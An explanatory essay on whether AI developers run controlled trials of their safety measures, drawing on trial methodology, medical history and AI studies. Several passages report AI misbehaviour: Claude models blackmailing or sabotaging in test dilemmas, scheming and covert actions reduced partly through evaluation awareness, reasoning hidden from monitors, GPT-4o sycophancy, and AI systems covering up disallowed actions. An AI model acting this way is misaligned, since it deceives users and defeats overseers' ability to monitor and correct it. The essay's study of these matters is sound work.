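# Why AI Developers Might Avoid Controlled Experiments on Their Own Safety Interventions

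## Controlled tests and the kinds of safety intervention

A *safety intervention* is any measure an AI developer takes to make its systems less likely to cause harm, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what users type and what the model answers, or reviewing a new model before release. These measures cost money, slow down releases and sometimes annoy users, so it matters whether they work and how well.

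The most direct way to find out whether a safety measure works is to compare what happens with and without it. Drug companies have to do this for new medicines, and online companies routinely do it for small changes to a web page. But organizations often adopt a practice and come to believe in it without ever making the comparison. AI developers might be doing the same with their safety interventions.

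### The vocabulary of trials

A *controlled experiment* compares what happens with an intervention to what happens without it, or with a different one, while other things are held equal. For example, a gardener might feed twenty tomato plants and leave another twenty in the same bed unfed. The unfed plants are the control group. The gardener uses them to estimate how the fed plants would have grown without the feed, which nobody can observe. *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* (Clarke, Conti and colleagues, 2019), a guide for people who run health services, describes evaluation as comparing the observed outcomes with those expected had nobody intervened.

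The gardener can still get a misleading result by choosing to feed the plants that look weakest, or the ones nearest the path. *Randomization* assigns plants to groups by chance, such as with a coin flip for each plant. Given enough plants, strong and weak seedlings will be split roughly evenly between the groups, and so will seedlings that differ in ways the gardener never noticed. This is the main reason to randomize, since careful matching can balance only what somebody has measured. A controlled experiment that assigns groups by chance is a *randomized controlled trial*, or RCT. An *A/B test* is an RCT that a company runs inside an online product, assigning users to different versions.

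*Blinding* means hiding which treatment each participant received, either from the participants or from the people who score the results. In a blind cola tasting, for example, the cups are unmarked so that people's expectations don't affect their answers.

A *surrogate outcome* is something easy to measure that is used in place of the benefit or harm that matters. For example, a dieter may track their weight when their concern is heart disease.

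*Equipoise* is real uncertainty among experts about which arm of a trial is better. If commuters disagree about which of two routes is faster, they lose nothing by flipping a coin each morning to choose one. It would be unreasonable to flip a coin over whether to wear a seat belt, because seat belts are known to make people safer. Much of the ethical argument about trials is about whether a given intervention is more like the routes or the seat belt.

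*Preregistration* means publishing a study's hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the data. Otherwise, researchers could choose a hypothesis that fits the results and present it as a prediction.

### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

Suppose a company usually logs about 25 harmful incidents a month with its chatbot, though some months are nearer 18 and others nearer 32. One month it logs 40. Managers are alarmed, engineers add a safeguard, and the next month's count is 26. That is 35 percent lower than the month before, but it is close to the usual 25, which is what the company should have expected if it had done nothing, so the drop is no sign that the safeguard had an effect.

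An unusually bad month is often partly the result of bad luck, which tends not to repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Companies add safeguards after bad months, when the numbers were likely to fall anyway, so it is hard to avoid crediting the safeguards for the fall.

A before-and-after comparison can also understate a safeguard's effect. If a new trick for getting round the chatbot's defences had been spreading, there might have been 60 incidents the next month without the safeguard. A safeguard that held the count at 40 would then have prevented 20 incidents, but the comparison would show no change.

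Now suppose the company had switched the safeguard on for a randomly chosen half of its users. If the 26 incidents split evenly, 13 in each half, there is no sign that the safeguard helped. If 6 occurred among users with the safeguard and 20 among those without it, it probably did help, because chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about one time in a hundred, provided the incidents are unrelated to one another. Whether the month was good or bad doesn't matter, because both halves were observed over the same month.

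The classic real case comes from road safety. In *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, Campbell and Ross studied a campaign that Connecticut's governor, Abraham Ribicoff, announced on 23 December 1955. That year, 324 people died on the state's roads, a record for the decade. Under the new rules, a first speeding conviction led to a thirty-day licence suspension. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and the governor credited the programme with saving forty lives.

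Campbell and Ross plotted nine years of deaths instead of two. The drop after the crackdown was less than half the size of the jump just before it, and drops nearly as large had happened in other years. They thought it plausible that the record toll had caused the crackdown, in which case a better year was likely to follow regardless. They then used four neighbouring states as a rough control group. Rhode Island's death rate fell even more than Connecticut's in 1956, but over the next three years it climbed while Connecticut's kept falling, which luck in a single year doesn't easily explain. They concluded that deaths had gone into a sustained decline, with "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown was responsible. Careful analysis without randomization can provide some evidence, but here it could not establish whether the crackdown had worked.

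They also list ways a comparison over time can fail for reasons other than chance. One that matters a great deal for AI is a change in how incidents are recorded. Recorded suicides in Prussia rose by 20 percent between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over record-keeping from local police. A developer that installs a better monitor faces the same problem. The monitor may prevent harm but also find incidents that nobody used to count, so the recorded total could rise while the actual total falls.

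People still make this mistake decades later, even in fields full of trained statisticians. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, notes that health programmes often recruit patients because their costs or test results are extreme, and that evaluators seldom estimate how far those numbers would have dropped without the programme. Linden suggests that evaluators may omit this estimate through ignorance, through ordinary bias, or deliberately. A misleading comparison can be convenient for whoever is selling the programme. *Digital health tools and point solutions* describes vendors who sign up patients after a heart attack and then compare their costs with those of the previous year, which include the heart attack.

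A randomized trial removes the problem, though the results sometimes disappoint the people running the programme. The Camden Coalition, a US organization, built a well-known programme for patients with complicated medical and social needs. *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* describes a 2020 RCT that found the programme had no significant effect on readmissions in the 180 days after patients left hospital. Some trials of similar programmes have found benefits, but nobody could have identified which programmes worked just by watching very sick patients get somewhat better.

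### What a developer can change, and what "without it" means

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) groups technical safeguards by whether they act during training, when a model becomes part of a product, or after release. For thinking about experiments, it is more useful to group interventions by what the developer changes (the model, the product or the organization), because that determines what can be compared.

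Some interventions change the model. A developer can filter the training data, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of removing virology papers that might help someone with dangerous biology. A developer can also use human ratings to train the model to refuse harmful requests. The unit of comparison is the training run, so a controlled test requires a second model trained the same way with that one step left out. A second run of a very large model is expensive, so a developer would more likely compare small models and hope that the result carries over. Putting ten thousand questions to each of two models measures those two models precisely, but it still compares only one training run on each side, and two runs of the same recipe can produce slightly different models.

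Other interventions leave the model alone and change the product around it. These include classifiers (separate programs that flag or block harmful text), monitors that look for suspicious patterns of use, warnings, reminders to take a break, and parental controls. A control group is easy to arrange, at least technically, because it can use the same model and product with the feature switched off. Developers can assign either users or conversations to the two groups, and the choice matters. If a classifier blocks someone in one conversation, that person may try again in another. If the second conversation is in the group without the classifier, the harm has only moved, and the trial will make the classifier look better than it is. Assigning whole users helps, although a determined attacker can open another account. For parental controls, it may make sense to assign whole families.

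The hardest interventions to compare are changes to the organization:

- *Red teaming*, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.
- Release reviews, in which staff decide whether a model is ready to go out.
- *Capability thresholds*, preset levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protections.
- Pauses in training.
- *Safety cases*, structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

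A controlled test of a safety procedure, such as pre-release review, compares teams or releases, and a developer has few of either. A control group with no review at all would require shipping an unreviewed model. It is more realistic to compare the usual review with a longer one, or teams that have adopted a procedure with teams that have not yet done so. Clarke and colleagues concede that randomized designs can be impractical, unethical or irrelevant for complex changes to health services, and the same will be true of some safety procedures.

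Red teaming also makes it easy to confuse testing a model with testing an intervention. A red team that finds thirty weaknesses has learned something about the model, but whether red teaming reduces harm depends on what the developer does about those weaknesses and what would have been found without the exercise. A developer can therefore test its models constantly without ever testing its own safety practices. Companies also publish plans for what they will do when a model crosses a capability threshold, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the effectiveness of these plans uncertain.

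Developers use several of these interventions at once, which further complicates what "without it" means. Suppose a model's training makes it refuse 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, and a classifier working alone would also catch 900. If the two fail independently, together they stop 990, so adding the classifier stops 90 more. If the same disguised requests get past both, adding it stops no more. The classifier's effect could therefore be 900, 90 or zero, depending on what else is running, and researchers running a trial have to specify which effect they want to measure. A developer deciding whether to keep a safeguard normally needs to know its effect with everything else left on.

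Two kinds of study come close to a full trial of a safety intervention and are easy to mistake for one. A *pre- and post-mitigation evaluation* runs the same test on a model with and without its safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) urges developers to publish both sets of results. Although the name suggests a before-and-after comparison, this method avoids the problem with the 40 incidents because the developer can put identical questions to both versions. The result is only a test score, often for several safeguards combined. An *uplift study* measures how much access to an AI system improves what people can do, such as planning a laboratory procedure. Many uplift studies are proper RCTs, but they usually compare people who have the AI with people who don't, so they test the AI rather than a safeguard. To test a safeguard, a study would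 have to give one group the system with the safeguard and another group the system without it.

### Four ways to fall short

A developer can fail to run a comparison, randomize it, measure real harm, or publish the result. A company worried about people who rely too heavily on its chatbot might add a message that appears after two hours of continuous use and suggests a break.

The developer might switch the message on for everyone on the same day, which leaves no comparison group. Or it might let users turn the message off and compare those who keep it with those who don't. This comparison is not randomized, and it is a poor one because the people who keep the message are probably the ones who already wanted to cut down.

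Suppose it does randomize, and finds that the message shortens sessions by ten minutes. Session length is a surrogate for what the company was worried about, which was distress and lost sleep, and a user who closes the chatbot at midnight may just open something else. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, takes from medicine the rule that a surrogate supports claims about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned. Published AI safety research rarely measures the real outcome. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 on AI safety, 93.8 percent relied on automated metrics, 1.1 percent included studies of people, and 0.8 percent drew on deployed systems. Because these labels come from the titles and abstracts of conference papers,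 they show what the field is used to counting as evidence but not what developers measure privately.

Finally, the company might run a trial properly but withhold the results, or publish only the favorable ones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes the one with a positive result. Every number in that paper could be accurate, and readers would still be misled because they wouldn't know about the other two trials.

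These failures are best treated separately because they have different causes. Someone who is sure a safeguard works sees no need for a comparison. Someone who thinks it wrong to withhold protection may accept a comparison but object to choosing at random who goes without it. Serious harms are rare, so even researchers willing to run a controlled test are tempted to measure surrogate outcomes instead. A company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to keep a result private, or not to run the test at all.

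The claim that AI developers avoid controlled experiments on their safety interventions is still a hypothesis. A thin public record can't establish it, because outsiders can't distinguish an unpublished trial from one that was never run. Trials may also be missing for reasons other than avoidance. Bengio and colleagues attribute the shortage of evidence on real-world effectiveness partly to the pace of development, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions before the models change again. A developer avoids a test only if it could have run a useful one without undue burden and chose not to. The hypothesis would gain support if a company routinely A/B tested its other features but exempted its safety features, and lose support if a company published a trial in which its own safeguard failed.

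## What AI developers test and what they leave untested

AI developers run controlled experiments on some of their safety interventions. They have published several on training methods, but much less work on whether the features around a chatbot protect its users, and even less on whether their internal rules and reviews prevent harm.

### Training methods

Anthropic published one of the more thorough experiments in May 2026. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly in invented ethical dilemmas. In one, a model learns from company emails that a man is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training this bad behaviour out. The tests gave models an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and Claude Sonnet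 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time on average across the three.

The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on thousands of examples of an AI resisting similar traps. This lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the example answers also included reasoning about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1 percent. Training on conversations less like the test, in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked about as well with less than a twentieth of the text.

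They also tested the method without one of its steps. To produce the advice conversations, Claude drafted an answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should act. Leaving out the rewriting raised the rate to 19 percent, so most of the benefit depended on that step.

The two kinds of training differed most on tests that resembled neither of them. Training on traps did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits, while training on advice conversations did better. Anthropic had already used trap training in two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It has therefore published evidence that one of its own safety interventions improved a test score without much improving behaviour elsewhere. This counts against the idea that developers avoid such experiments altogether, though publishing was probably easier because Anthropic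 had by then moved on to newer models and other training.

The evidence is weaker for the products people use. Kutasov and colleagues ran their experiments mainly on mid-sized and small models. They report that Anthropic has used the new methods on every Claude model since Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but the company also changed other parts of training, so this is a before-and-after comparison. At least one Anthropic team had become more guarded by December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in narrow settings. The update also mentions real cases of Claude and other AI systems attacking outside computer systems or trying to cover up actions their developers had disallowed.

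OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, ran a similar experiment on *scheming*, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. Since nobody can observe scheming directly, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), they trained two models to reason about a short set of anti-scheming rules before acting. Covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent in o4-mini. Different researchers had built the more than 180 test situations so that the models could not pass by repeating what they had practised.

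The effect looked smaller in conditions closer to real use. On conversations resembling those that ChatGPT has with its users, the same training reduced deception by a little over half, from 31.4 percent to 14.2 percent. OpenAI cautions against comparing the two results directly because the tests measure deception differently. But it offers *evaluation awareness* as another possible explanation. A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, and the anti-scheming training had made the models recognize tests more often. When the researchers edited the models' written reasoning, covert actions became more common if they removed remarks about a possible test and rarer if they added them. Some of the fall from 13 percent to 0.4 percent may therefore come from o3 getting better at spotting tests.

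That check was a good one, but it may be getting harder to repeat because it relies on models writing out their reasoning. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning gives monitors less information than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Cost does not seem to be a serious obstacle to this kind of experiment, at least on small models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented training fixes for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent trained its target model for about half an hour on a single chip, then measured the result. The best fixes beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up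 to eight hours each, and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

These experiments didn't need random assignment, because both arms start as copies of the same model and have no earlier differences to balance. Their weakness is that they count bad behaviour on benchmarks and in invented situations. Even the tests using conversations modelled on ChatGPT's real traffic measure what the model said, not what happened to the user. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which announced the work with AI agents, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" and uses benchmarks that measure common failures instead.

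### Safeguards on released models

In March 2025, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* found that few of the companies it reviewed had published test results for their models both with and without safeguards.

OpenAI published the most complete comparison. Its report on the o1 model gave detailed results with and without safeguards on tasks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, but didn't explain how often that version still refused and published no matching results with the safeguards on. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards and reported that refusals had become more frequent, but gave no rates.

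Meta publicly described its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 in a single sentence that did not make clear which version it had tested. In Meta's cybersecurity tests, models supposedly running without guardrails still refused some requests, so the tests had no true condition without guardrails. Alibaba published a cursory check of Qwen 2 with its safeguards on. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model included no safety tests.

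All of these models are now old, and the companies may report more today. But some of the problems persisted after that review. Bengio and colleagues, writing in November 2025, cite research that found companies' evaluation reports still left out details readers need to interpret them.

Outsiders can run only the half of this comparison that uses safeguards, because companies keep their unprotected models private. The same March 2025 paper includes a small test of models with safeguards, using 39 dangerous chemistry questions. GPT-4o complied with about half of them, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10 to 15 percent. As a substitute for testing the models without safeguards, the researchers used multiple-choice questions mild enough that the models rarely refused.

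A developer may have decent reasons for not having a version without safeguards to compare against. A model often learns to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests in the same round of training, so the company may have to build that version specially and then guard it against theft. These are real burdens, but OpenAI managed them for o1.

Testing what a model can do is different from testing its safeguards, though the same reports often cover both. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added stronger protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Those tests could not measure how well the protections worked. The randomized biology trial by the research group Active Site also tested capability rather than safeguards.

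### Features around the chatbot

Randomized trials should be easiest to run on products, and OpenAI has helped run a substantial one. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers joined a team at the MIT Media Lab to study how ChatGPT affects people's emotional lives. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, published in March 2025, describes the trial as preregistered.

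*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral chatbot voice or a more expressive one. They also randomly assigned people to choose their own topics, follow personal prompts or follow impersonal ones, which made nine groups of roughly 110 people. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. These outcomes are much closer to real harm than benchmark scores are.

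But the trial compared design choices, and no group had a safeguard that the others lacked. Its most worrying result was that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day finished the month lonelier and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and dependent they were at the start. Participants chose how long to spend, so this is only a correlation, and loneliness could just as easily have caused the longer use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the changes they saw across all nine groups.

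Even the comparison of voice with text may be biased. Voice users were somewhat less lonely and less dependent than text users in an analysis that held daily use constant. But the voice affected daily use. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, and people with text averaged 4.35. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can bring back the bias that random assignment removed.

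The study did produce the idea of nudging people in marathon sessions to take a break as a safeguard. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that the safety researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team for it. Three employees said some people at the company considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected. OpenAI launched break reminders in August 2025.

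The sceptics had a point, because the trial didn't include a reminder and provided little evidence about marathon sessions. Its heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. But these limits were a reason to run a better study. OpenAI could already run A/B tests, so it could have shown the reminder to a random half of the people who stayed on for hours. Leaving the reminder out was also a decision about users' safety, and the company had no better evidence for leaving it out than for adding it. A before-and-after comparison would be unreliable here too, because OpenAI introduced the reminders after a series of alarming reports.

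A university team has shown that outsiders can study warnings like these in ordinary use without a developer's cooperation. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that flags worrying chatbot replies, such as flattery or overconfident claims, and tested it with 45 frequent users for two weeks. Nearly all said they had become more aware of the risks, but their behaviour did not clearly change. Although such a small study could easily miss a modest change, a developer that had measured only awareness would have counted the warnings as a success.

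OpenAI made a much larger mistake of this kind in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was so eager to please that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why testing didn't stop the release. The company ran its usual safety checks, which concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes questions. It then ran an A/B test on a small number of users, who liked the new model, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use.

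There is no reason to doubt the A/B test's result. A randomized test can show which version users prefer, but users may prefer a model because it flatters them. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, so the A/B test was partly checking whether the model had learned to win the approval that its training rewarded. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers did say that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after the rollout finished.

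Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI suspects that the changes did harm in combination, the same problem that arises with overlapping safeguards. Afterwards the company promised to add tests for sycophancy, improve its A/B tests, and let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B results looked good.

This partly fits the suspicion that companies run trials on whether people like a product and use other methods for safety. In the process OpenAI described, safety was a set of checks to pass before the A/B test, which measured approval and use. But this is one company's account of one period, and it doesn't rule out separate trials of individual safeguards.

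### Rules, reviews and red teams

Published evidence is thinnest for what developers do as organizations. Bengio and colleagues report that at least twelve companies had published safety frameworks by November 2025. They also cite an OECD analysis of 20 organizations that reported on their safety practices under a voluntary G7 scheme. Most combined measurements with expert judgement, but few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice.

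That is much easier than running a controlled experiment. A company could do it by keeping a list of incidents and noting which control should have stopped each one. Other research that Bengio and colleagues cite found that even leading firms with formal frameworks often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. Without such a record, a company would struggle to make even the kind of before-and-after comparison that misled Connecticut's governor.

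Anthropic has made a rare comparison of one safety process with another. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for finding *jailbreaks*, tricks that get past a model's safeguards, that would do at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, and declared the goal complete in October. Announcing the standard eight months ahead was good practice because it made a poor result harder to redefine as a success. However, Anthropic judged its own work, and the standard covered only the jailbreaks found.

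Researchers can test organizational safeguards much more rigorously if the organization is made of software. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine, one managing and eight writing code, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less. The researchers chose these numbers so that no program could do both, which forced the agents to decide how much safety to give up.

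With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for an agent working alone. The researchers then tried several remedies, running each arrangement about 30 times on each model. A shared group chat helped only sometimes. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the authority to change any agent's code, raised the share of cases caught by 26 points on average across the models. Combining the lead with a written safety specification raised it by 32 points.

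Several of the remedies Srinivasan and colleagues tested mention safety in the agents' instructions, and the mention alone might make agents more careful. So for comparison they ran the lone agent both with and without two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety, and judged the teams against the range between the two. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, the gap between teams and single agents was smaller, at 3 to 17 points, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap this time. The combined remedy was again the most reliable, though with one model it closed the gap only partly.

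These numbers are weak evidence about how a company would behave, because human reviewers have reputations and deadlines, and the agents' decisions affected a score on 100 patient records rather than any patients. The advantage of the AI team is that a researcher can run it thirty times from the same starting point with one rule changed. A developer could still test some of the same questions in a trial across its own teams, such as whether a named safety lead does better than mutual review. Developers that hand work to groups of AI agents can test their arrangements directly.

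The table below lists the public evidence, which may omit trials companies ran privately. Meta, for instance, privately studied its products' effects on users before leaks and lawsuits made some of that work public.

| Intervention | Compared with an alternative? | Assigned by chance? | Real outcomes measured? | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods (Kutasov and colleagues; OpenAI) | Yes | No need, as both arms start from the same model | No, mostly invented situations | Yes, including a method that generalized badly |
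| All safeguards on a released model | Rarely in reports up to March 2025; OpenAI's o1 was an exception | No need | No, test scores | Unevenly |
| Voice and topic in ChatGPT (Fang and colleagues) | Yes, but not a safeguard | Yes | Partly, through questionnaires | Yes |
| Break reminders in ChatGPT | Not in the trial that prompted the idea | Not in that trial | Not in that trial | The trial was published, but it did not test reminders |
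| GPT-4o update of April 2025 (OpenAI) | Yes, but not a safeguard | Yes | No, approval and use | Described after the withdrawal, without figures |
| Automated red teaming (Anthropic) | Yes, with bug bounties | No, one system against one set of bounties | No, jailbreaks found | Yes, in a company update |
| Company rules and release reviews | Few of 20 organizations even check controls against outcomes | Difficult with so few releases | Seldom | Mostly descriptions of the rules |
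| Safety roles in teams of AI agents (Srinivasan and colleagues) | Yes | No need | No, scores on simulated tasks | Yes |

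## Confidence that the practice already works

The simplest reason not to test a safety measure is being sure that it works. A test then seems like a waste of money, and perhaps a danger to whoever goes without the measure. Experts may also avoid proposing a test because doing so means admitting doubt, which can weaken their authority. Both reasons are best documented in medicine, partly because some doctors ran the tests anyway.

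### Cochrane and the coronary care units

In the 1960s, hospitals began treating heart attacks in coronary care units, where trained staff constantly monitored patients' hearts and could shock them back into rhythm. Archie Cochrane, a Scottish epidemiologist working in Wales, wanted to compare these units with care at home from a family doctor. He described what happened in *Professor A L Cochrane in interview with Max Blythe*, a 1987 recording in the video archive of the Royal College of Physicians and Oxford Brookes University.

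Cochrane and Gordon Mather, a physician in Bristol, expected their local ethics committees to refuse a randomized trial. Officials in London wanted the trial, so they set up a panel and asked heart specialists to bring any evidence that the units helped. Cochrane and Mather spent two days criticizing that evidence. The chairman concluded that there was no evidence of benefit and that a trial was therefore ethical. The next day, the cardiologists in Cardiff told Cochrane they didn't care what people in London had said and would not take part.

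Their confidence is easy to understand. A cardiologist who restarts a patient's heart has seen the unit save a life. But nobody can tell which patients would have recovered just as well at home, or which deaths the stress of going to hospital might have caused.

Mather ran the trial in Bristol and three other centres, with Cochrane's help. *On failing well* (Lamont, 2014) quotes Cochrane's account of an early committee meeting. At that stage slightly fewer patients had died at home than in hospital, though the difference was not statistically significant. Before the meeting, Cochrane wrote a second report with the deaths swapped, so that hospital appeared to have fewer, and showed it to some cardiologists. They called him unethical and told him to stop the trial at once. He then gave them the true figures and challenged them to demand, just as vehemently, that the coronary care units close,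 but they were silent.

This story comes from Cochrane, who enjoyed provoking his colleagues. The London panel had looked for good evidence for the units and found none. If the cardiologists had already had such evidence, their reaction would have been defensible, because even a weak result can add to a strong case.

*Myocardial infarction* (Mather, Morgan and colleagues, 1976) reported the final results for 450 men under 70. After 28 days, 12 percent of the home group and 14 percent of the hospital group had died. By 330 days the figures were 20 and 27 percent. Chance could explain the difference, so the trial didn't show that home was safer. But the 95 percent confidence interval for that difference ran from 14.5 percentage points in favour of home to 1.3 points in favour of hospital, so the units were probably saving few lives, if any, among men like these.

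The result had limits. Family doctors decided which patients to enter, and they were more likely to leave out those with dangerously low blood pressure. Only 99 of the men saw a doctor within two hours, when the risk of death is highest. Treatment has also changed a great deal since, and Cochrane claimed only that the units did no good "at that time". He recalled that the trial still had little effect and that the Royal College of Physicians took a poor view of it.

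### Admitting doubt

To enter a patient in a randomized trial, a doctor has to admit that nobody knows which treatment is better. Taylor, Margolese and Soskolne studied how surgeons coped with this in a survey published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1984. The surgeons were lead investigators in an American trial that compared removing the whole breast with removing only the tumour, and the trial was recruiting too slowly. Of the 94 surgeons surveyed, 91 replied. Those who had not entered all their eligible patients gave these reasons:

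| Reason | Share of surgeons |
|---|---|
| Worry that the trial would affect the doctor-patient relationship | 73% |
| Difficulty with informed consent | 38% |
| Dislike of open discussions involving uncertainty | 22% |
| Conflict between the roles of scientist and clinician | 18% |
| Practical difficulty in following the procedures | 9% |
| Feeling personally responsible if one treatment proved worse | 8% |

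These surgeons had agreed to help run the trial, so most of them presumably accepted that the question was open. But they found it hard to say so to a frightened patient who wanted a recommendation. The trial eventually found that women lived just as long if they kept the breast, so many of the larger operations had been unnecessary.

Taylor, Feldstein and colleagues (1994) surveyed doctors about cancer trials and found that 83 percent saw randomization and a fixed protocol as a serious challenge to making individual treatment decisions. The doctors also thought they entered patients in trials at six times the actual rate. People who believe in testing can therefore do much less of it than they think, and this may be true of AI developers too.

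Sometimes the objection was more openly about status. When Cochrane lectured on heart trials in Germany, doctors who considered him unethical reacted furiously. Over dinner afterwards, his host explained that controlled trials were for the pharmaceutical industry and that "Gentlemen don't do them."

An AI developer faces a version of the surgeons' problem. Suppose it has told parents that a new filter protects their children. To run a trial, it would have to switch the filter off for some families and, if asked why, admit that it doesn't know whether the filter works. That would be embarrassing even if the trial showed that the filter works very well.

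### What a test is worth to someone who is sure

Suppose *L* is an organization's loss from keeping a practice that doesn't work, including the money spent on it and the harm that a better measure would have prevented. A decisive test, meaning one that always gives the right answer, would reveal the failure and prevent this loss. If the practice works, the test changes nothing. The value of the test is therefore the probability that the practice doesn't work, multiplied by *L*.

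A manager who is 95 percent sure that the practice works values the test at 0.05*L*. But if 40 percent of such practices fail, the test is really worth 0.40*L*, eight times as much. With *L* at $1 million, the manager values the test at $50,000 when it is worth $400,000. If the test costs $100,000, the manager will turn it down even though it is worth four times its price, and the only error is the overconfident 95 percent estimate.

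Real tests are rarely decisive, which makes overconfidence more damaging. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, and a manager is 95 percent sure of each of 100 practices. The manager expects 95 to work and 5 not to. On those numbers, the test will wrongly fail 19 of the good practices and correctly fail 4 of the bad ones. If a practice fails, the manager will therefore put the odds of a false alarm at 19 to 4 and carry on as before. Since neither result would change the manager's mind, the test has no value to the manager, even if it is free.

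Now suppose that only 60 of the 100 practices work. The same test fails 12 of those and 32 of the 40 that don't work, so a bad result is correct nearly three-quarters of the time. Someone who started with that much doubt would act on a bad result.

When a developer skips a cheap and informative test of an expensive safeguard, either its staff are almost certain that the safeguard works, or something other than confidence is stopping them. If a useless safeguard costs a company $20 million, a decisive test is worth $1 million even to someone who is 95 percent sure the safeguard works. Switching a feature off for some users of a chatbot that already runs A/B tests should usually cost much less than that, and so should a half-hour training run on a small model.

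### How often trusted practices fail

The 40 percent in this example comes from a review of medical research. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad et al., 2013) covered every original article that one leading medical journal published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 363 tested a practice doctors were already using. In 146 of the 363 (40 percent), the practice was no better than a lesser alternative, a finding known as a *medical reversal*. Another 138 (38 percent) confirmed the practice, and the remaining 79 were inconclusive.

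Other fields have had worse results, though mostly with newer ideas. In 2013 the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, an American non-profit, counted 90 educational programmes and practices that researchers had tested in randomized trials for the Institute of Education Sciences, the US government's education research agency. Only 11 had clear positive effects. Kohavi and colleagues reported in 2009 that only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were designed to improve.

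"Failure" means something different in each case. A reading programme that does no better than ordinary teaching may still teach children to read. An established medical practice has usually stayed in use for years, while a new button on a web page has only been discussed and approved by a team.

The 40 percent figure also can't be extended to everything doctors do, because researchers tend to test practices that somebody already doubts, and a leading journal may prefer results that overturn accepted practice. Suppose 200 of 1,000 practices are controversial, and 40 percent of those are useless, compared with 5 percent of the other 800. Then 12 percent of all the practices are useless, but researchers who test only the controversial ones will find that 40 percent are.

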